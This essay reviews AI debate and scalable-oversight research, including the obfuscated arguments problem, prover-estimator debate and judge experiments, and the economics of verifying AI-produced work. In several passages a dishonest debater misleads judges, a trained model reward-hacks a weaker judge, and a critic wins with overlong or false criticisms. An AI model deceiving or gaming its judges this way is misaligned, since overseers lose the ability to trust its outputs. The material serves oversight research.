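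Doubly-efficient debate is designed so that an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. One debater makes a claim and writes out every step of its argument. The other picks a step it says is wrong, and people judge only that step.

Suppose an AI system reviews the published studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study because of a flaw in the method, and estimates that 75% of people would agree that the flaw is clear. A second system disputes the estimate. Human raters then need to check only that study, not the rest of the review, and the first system wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

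The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be large. If a change in people's judgements changes the conclusion's probability by at most the same amount, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Proofs of this type are rarely optimized to keep such numbers down, so a practical version would presumably use far fewer judgements and accept a weaker guarantee. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) concludes that the judge needs to read very little of a debate's transcript, though it uses a simpler model that leaves out disagreement between human raters.

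The method assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that those judgements are sound. The claimant must also write out the whole of an argument that people could check in full if they had the time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be impossible, because an AI system might reach its answer in a few steps that only it can follow, while the version that people could check is far too long to produce.

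### Errors that neither side can locate

If an argument is too long to write out, the debaters can divide the claim into parts and explore only the part they disagree about. Barnes and Christiano tried this with human debaters and report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the error. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

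A quick test can show that a very large product of two primes isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says of each range that it contains none. At least one of these statements must be false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to say which, and that may be beyond any existing computer. If the honest debater picks a range at random, the dishonest debater divides it again, and they will almost certainly end up arguing about a true statement.

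The judge can't rule against every debater whose argument is long. Suppose an honest debater gives a correct argument with 1,000 steps, and the opponent insists that one of them is wrong but can't say which. The judge finds nothing wrong with the steps examined in the debate and hears that there is an error somewhere, which is also what happens when the argument is flawed and the opponent can't locate the error.

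Barnes and Christiano didn't think the factoring example would fool anyone for long, because the honest side could explain that factors are hard to find. They were more worried by their debates about physics, where they could build misleading arguments of this type for every question they had been studying. The dishonest side picked a supporting claim that had about a 50% chance of being true even if the main answer was wrong, and argued for it. After enough repetitions, it had a collection of plausible false claims to build on, and Barnes and Christiano had no solution to this problem.

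### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues replied in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) with a protocol that no longer requires the honest side to find the error. One AI system, the prover, answers the question and divides its argument into a few smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each combination of those claims is to be true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low, says which, and divides that claim in turn.

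Each round compares the estimator's earlier probability with the one implied by its new probabilities, and the last round compares the estimator's probability with a person's judgement. The prover gains points if it was right about the direction of the error and loses points if it was wrong. It also earns some points at the start if the estimator agrees with its answer.

In the factoring example, suppose the smaller factor is equally likely to be in any of four ranges. The estimator gives the number no chance of being prime and each range a 25% chance of containing the factor. A dishonest prover can't tell whether 25% is too high or too low for any particular range, so on average it gains nothing by picking one, and the estimator doesn't lose just because it can't find the factor.

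An honest prover faces a new difficulty because the estimator can express a little doubt about every claim. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that survive small doubts, a property called stability. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. Overturning the majority would take errors in about 50 of the 200, so if each study had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of overturning it would be at most 4%. A 1,000-step proof that any error ruins is much less stable. If exactly one step is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the one, then each step has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong but the proof is certain to fail.

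The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. This error is safe, but it rules out a lot of good work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker such as Lean for mathematical claims and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. A software developer could make the argument for their code more stable by supplying many tests, so that it doesn't depend on any one of them.

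Several problems remain. The honest prover must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly. The bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of about 4,000 if each claim has four parts, and about a billion if it has ten. The reward for honesty also shrinks with each round. With ten rounds and the drug example's level of stability, producing a useful training signal could take on the order of a million debates. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists, and its method of constructing one requires the right answers, which nobody would have in practice.

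A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the original theorem by changing the definition of stability. It is still unknown whether training can find the honest strategies. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator to debate questions about long texts, and the systems fell into uninformative or exploitative strategies. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory and how such models learn. They may be right, but their starting model had only one billion parameters and sometimes failed to state a valid probability before training, so the result is weak evidence about what large models would do.

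### Debates with human judges

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. Researchers usually make the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a finding that judges agree more often with stronger advisers and so become less accurate.

In earlier experiments, debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. It helped less, or not at all, when the judge had the same information as the debaters, so some of the gains probably came from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

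Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for a series of experiments about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose which of two statements was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. There was no real change in accuracy when a single adviser replaced the debate (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

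This is good evidence that an opponent helps, but 57.6% is not much better than chance. Accuracy started below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. On related questions that the debate hadn't covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was nowhere near statistically significant, so the data don't support the researchers' claim that the benefit carried over. Groups did better, with a weighted vote raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

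People can also fall for a debater's tricks. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports on debates in which one side exploited a known cognitive bias. Of the eight judges who based their decisions on inconsistencies in the arguments, only two chose the side that exploited the bias, compared with 119 of the other 188 (63%). Eight people are too few to show that looking for inconsistencies protects a judge. But noticing the bias didn't seem to help much, since 8 of the 13 judges who alluded to it chose that side anyway. Wentworth's worry that jurors can miss a flaw even after somebody has exposed it therefore seems reasonable.

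### Debates with AI judges

An AI judge costs much less than a person, so developers would like to use one during training. Carro and colleagues found that with debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The drop could be chance, but most of the AI judges they tested did not improve nearly as much as people did.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied what determines whether debate works. In their version of debate, one model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether it is right. They tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In three, the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, without leading them to reject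 many more right ones. In the other two, the critic had no effect.

In the pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the others, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check both conditions before relying on a critic.

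One criticism provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. For tasks like these, a critic may be enough. Longer debates could still be useful, because according to the theory they should help with questions that a single criticism can't settle.

Debate may be more useful for training. A model that learns from an AI judge's scores can learn to write wrong answers that the judge accepts, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. When they also trained the model to act as a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Accuracy reached 77.3% when they trained the model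 on the correct answers instead of the judge's scores.

The fact that accuracy held up matters more than the two extra percentage points, because on a task without an answer key, a developer couldn't see when accuracy had peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop. But these results could be measured only because mathematics problems have known answers, and judges may be easier to fool on vaguer tasks.

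The critic could also fool the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting criticisms to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a complicated mistake. In a similar experiment that Kenton and colleagues cite, accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with false criticisms.

### When the criticism is itself an inverted task

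An AI critic can write "this function may fail if two users call it at once" in a second. If the criticism is wrong, a person may need hours to confirm that no overlap between the two calls causes a failure, as with the false reports sent to curl.

A working demonstration of a flaw avoids much of this work, as it does for vulnerability reports. But developers who require one will miss real flaws that are hard to reproduce. Other flaws are hard to explain, and McAleese and colleagues warn that a bug can be spread over many lines of a program.

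Debate can sometimes make a difficult criticism easy to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine an AI reviewer that says a function returns the wrong value. The AI system that wrote the code goes through the calculation step by step, and the reviewer replies that one step relies on a library that doesn't work as described. The first system cites the library's manual. The reviewer answers that the company has a different version installed. A person can check the installed version in seconds without understanding the rest of the code.

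Some disputes don't narrow like this. If a critic says that a research report gives too much weight to weak studies, the two sides may still disagree about how much weight each study deserves, and the judge would have to read the studies to decide.

When a critic reports that a program has no flaws, checking the report directly means searching the whole program, which is the work the critic was supposed to save. It is easier to test the critic by planting known flaws. If it finds 45 of 50, it probably misses about 10% of flaws like those. But real flaws may be different. The bugs that OpenAI's programmers planted were more serious, and harder for people to catch, than the ChatGPT mistakes that reviewers had already found.

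## What happens to the cost gap when both sides use AI

AI can reduce the work of finding flaws, but the people submitting work can use it too. Whether more or less work goes unchecked depends on how many items arrive, how long each takes to check, and how many hours the checkers have.

### Volume, checking cost and capacity

When checkers can't get through everything,

share checked = capacity ÷ (volume × checking cost per item)

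Suppose a journal receives 100 papers a month, each takes five hours to check, and its reviewers can spare 400 hours. AI then triples the number of papers and also speeds up checking:

| | Papers a month | Hours to check one | Checked | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 5 | 80 | 20 |
| AI halves checking time | 300 | 2.5 | 160 | 140 |
| AI cuts checking time to a quarter | 300 | 1.25 | 300 | 0 |

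When checking takes half as long, reviewers can check twice as many papers, but the number left unchecked each month grows sevenfold because submissions more than double. The share they check rises only if the time per check falls by a larger factor than the number of papers grows. Curl's maintainers had a similar problem in 2026, when a larger share of reports was confirmed, but they received twice as many and had more work.

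Lower error rates don't guarantee fewer errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency whose applications triple while its error rate halves. If it used to approve 2 harmful applications out of 100, it now approves 3 out of 300.

*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) accounts for the share of checking that machines can do without human time. If machines do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, 60% gets checked. If volume doubles, that falls to 40%, because people then have time for only a quarter of the rest. But if machines can do all of the checking, as Lean's kernels nearly can for formal proofs, everything still gets checked as volume grows.

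Human reviewing capacity can grow too. Gan finds that ICLR, a large AI conference, has maintained about four reviews per paper since 2021, although the reviews have become shorter since 2022 and reviewers less confident. Some of the extra capacity comes from AI. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of ICLR's 2026 reviews in full, against the conference's rules.

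*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) shows that AI can reduce the average human time per task and still lengthen the queue. Suppose a team receives one task every two hours on average, at random times, and each task takes exactly an hour. By the paper's formula, the average wait before anyone starts a task is half an hour. Suppose instead that AI drafts the work and a person reviews each draft in 18 minutes, but 5% of drafts contain a mistake that later takes ten hours to repair. The average human time per task falls from 60 minutes to 48, but the average wait rises to about two and a quarter hours because other tasks have to wait while the team makes repairs.

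If the team had been busy 97% of the time before AI, the same change would have shortened the wait from about 16 hours to under 12. When the queue is long, each minute of review also delays more people, so in the model a sensible reviewer checks fewer drafts.

### The case that the gap widens

Scientific submissions are growing quickly. Jayaram and colleagues count 23,838 submissions to the three leading AI conferences in 2023 and 45,354 in 2025, and estimate about 73,900 for 2026. They say they can't show how much of this growth AI caused. In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) cites data from a journal submission system where invitations to review more than doubled between 2018 and 2024, while the share accepted fell from 43% to 22%. These changes roughly cancel out, so accepted invitations may have grown only slightly.

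Ma argues that better AI alone won't fix this. Even if the best models become reliable, paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) and careless authors can still use worse ones, and both gain from any system that rewards papers for looking plausible. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section began requiring survey articles to pass peer review before being posted, because AI had made papers without new results easy to write.

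Ma also argues that a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, but a better checker still has to examine each paper separately. This is less convincing, because an AI checker can examine thousands of papers at once, just as an AI writer can produce them. Ma's evidence that automated checkers are weak comes from 2025 benchmarks, and newer models have done much better.

In Achim's economic model, researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only its scope, such as how many experiments it includes. When experiments are expensive, weak researchers don't find it worthwhile to imitate strong ones. As experiments get cheaper, the editor has to ask for more of them to tell the two groups apart, perhaps ten instead of five, and reviewers have more to check. Eventually even a skilful editor can't keep the groups apart without requiring too much reviewing, and more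 of the reviewers' time goes to weak papers. Reviewers in the model volunteer in proportion to how much their reviews contribute to science, so they may then offer less time.

In the same model, if the editor can see quality directly, making research easier to produce never reduces the amount of verified knowledge and may increase it. The damage therefore comes from losing a signal of quality, which an accurate first check could replace if it took little effort. Achim hasn't tested the model's predictions against data.

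Catalini and colleagues extend the argument to the whole economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. The worrying tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A firm may still automate them because it keeps the savings while other people bear much of the harm.

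They also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink because beginners get less practice. The same may happen among software engineers. Gan makes a similar prediction but stresses that it is untested. If it's right, the shortage won't appear until the beginners missing today would have become senior.

Catalini and colleagues largely assume their conclusion when they tie verification to human time. They defend this assumption by arguing that AI checkers give false confidence because the checkers share blind spots with the AI systems they check. Much of their argument therefore depends on how good AI checkers are and how much their mistakes differ from the producer's.

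### Ma's blueprints

Ma proposes that authors supply a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram of its argument that a computer can also read. Its main parts are claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, joined by labelled links such as "supports" and "contradicts". For the claim that a drug slows tumours, the author might link the mouse experiment as evidence and add the assumption that treated mice ate as much as the others. A reviewer who doubts that assumption can attach a "risk" to the claim, and the author then has to answer it or revise the claim. Each reviewer can check a different part without reading the whole paper.

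Ma took the idea from a tool that mathematicians use to divide long Lean proofs into small pieces. Lean can confirm each piece, but no program can confirm that a mouse experiment supports a claim about a drug. Ma's prototype only warns about structural problems, such as a claim that an author marks as supported without linking any evidence to it.

Like other certificates, a blueprint saves work only if enough people use it. Most papers have only a few reviewers, so blueprints would have to help later readers too or take much less work to make. Ma expects AI agents to do much of that work, but then somebody has to check that the blueprint matches the paper. Authors can also fake a blueprint. Ma admits that nobody has yet tested whether blueprints save time.

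### Whether models check better than they produce

Automating the checks would avoid the limit on human hours. The computer scientist Monperrus argues in an essay that AI-written work needs AI reviewers because people can't read as fast as machines. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) recommends using AI for tests such as rerunning a paper's code, rather than to imitate reviewers' opinions. *Flow-by-Flow* objects that a person is still accountable and has to verify the AI's checks. But that person can test the AI on a sample instead of repeating every check.

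*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models check difficult mathematics. Three leading models wrote 200 solutions to competition problems, and mathematicians marked each of the 1,860 steps as right or wrong. The marking took over 500 hours, including several rounds of review, or about two and a half hours per solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed at most 15 minutes to write a solution, so when people did the checking, it took longer than producing the answer.

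GPT-5 was the best of the 29 AI checkers, with an average accuracy of 86.5% across right and wrong steps. Weak checkers called almost every step correct. Pandit and colleagues also had the three models that wrote the solutions check their own work. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly.

Comparing a model's accuracy at judging steps with its accuracy at writing them is weaker evidence of checking skill than it seems. If 60% of the steps a model writes are right and it approves them all, 60% of its judgments are right too. It can therefore match its writing score without checking anything, and only accuracy above that score reflects skill at checking.

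Davidson and colleagues found a similar advantage for facts. When they trained models on invented facts, the models learned to recognise a fact before they could state it, and later training on other material damaged recognition less than recall. They also tested GPT-5.4 on basketball scores from around 2013. It gave the right score 50% of the time, but when asked to check a score, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If two people disagreed about a score and one was right, GPT-5.4, asked about each answer separately, would accept only the right answer 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time.

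But yes-or-no questions are easier to guess. A model that could give half the scores correctly and guessed at random on the rest would answer 75% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. GPT-5.4 averaged 84%, so its real advantage at checking is smaller than the gap between 50% and 84%.

Wrong answers can be harder to catch when a stronger model produces them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Strong models tended to make mistakes consistent with the rest of their reasoning, while weak ones often contradicted themselves.

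Suppose the weak producer gets 40 of 100 answers wrong and the strong one gets 10 wrong. At those detection rates, the checker misses about 13 of the weak producer's errors and 8 of the strong one's. The strong producer is still safer, but undetected errors fall much less than total errors. The study's models are all old, so the exact rates matter less than the pattern.

### Finding errors in scientific papers

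Newer models find many of the errors deliberately added to real papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints for *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026). With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 61.3% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and 81.1% of those in the machine learning papers. In astrophysics, misrepresented sources were the hardest errors to catch. The researchers' own system, which reads the cited papers, found 46.7% of them, and no other system found more than 26.7%. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%.

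In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71 for about four cents each, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures.

AI also does well on real errors, which may be harder to find than planted ones. Jayaram and colleagues tested Google's Paper Assistant Tool on 29 benchmark errors that had led to corrections or retractions in mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% on its own and 89.7% when the tool had it examine each part of a paper in depth. The best result in the benchmark's original paper was 21.1%, but part of the improvement comes from a more lenient grading method.

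None of this shows how much human time the checkers save. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, and Litvak didn't measure how many were right. If a person needs five minutes to judge each comment, that is more than four hours per paper. The newest model tested, GPT-6 Astra, flags about 15 issues per paper on a benchmark in *K2-Horizon* (2026), compared with 2 to 7 for other models. The benchmark lists only about 3.6 known issues per paper and doesn't penalise extra reports, so many of Astra's could be either unlisted real flaws or false alarms.

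An older checker gives some reason for optimism about false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that people examined 316 mistakes the checker had flagged in published AI papers and found that 83.2% were real.

### Why checkers can improve while the backlog grows

These benchmarks measure how well a checker does on a fixed set of papers. A journal's backlog also depends on how many papers arrive, and authors may submit more as writing gets easier. Chen and Stratton's simulation of software firms similarly depends on how fast work is produced compared with how fast it is reviewed.

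Authors can also use the same checker before they submit. Suppose a paper has ten errors and a checker finds eight. If the author fixes those eight, the paper is much better, but a reviewer who runs the same checker may find nothing, because it misses the two that remain. Running it again may not help. When Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on the same papers, the extra runs found no additional errors. A different model would find some of the missed errors, which is why pooling the systems helped so much.

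Models from different companies still share some errors. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each over 90% accurate on past share prices, but failed on the same questions more than twice as often as chance would predict. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found that models more readily accept a wrong answer if they were already likely to make the same mistake. For example, if a faulty calculator gives 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, a model that tends to make that mistake is less likely to notice that the answer should be 127.

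Researchers have also found that models often fail to act on their own checks. On some logic problems, models that correctly rejected an answer when asked to judge it still used it 93–100% of the time when solving the problem. A developer can avoid this by having ordinary software discard whatever the model rejects.

People who want to get a bad paper accepted can exploit a checker's mistakes by submitting many versions. If each version has an independent 10% chance of passing, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of 22 will pass. Writing 22 versions used to take months, but AI can do it in an afternoon.

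Authors who want their papers to be right can use AI to find errors before submission, so that reviewers don't have to. Google let authors at two computer science conferences run its AI review tool before submitting, and it reviewed more than 4,700 papers. At ICML, 35.4% of the 733 authors who answered a survey said the tool had found a theoretical error that took over an hour to fix, though authors who found it useful may have been more likely to respond.
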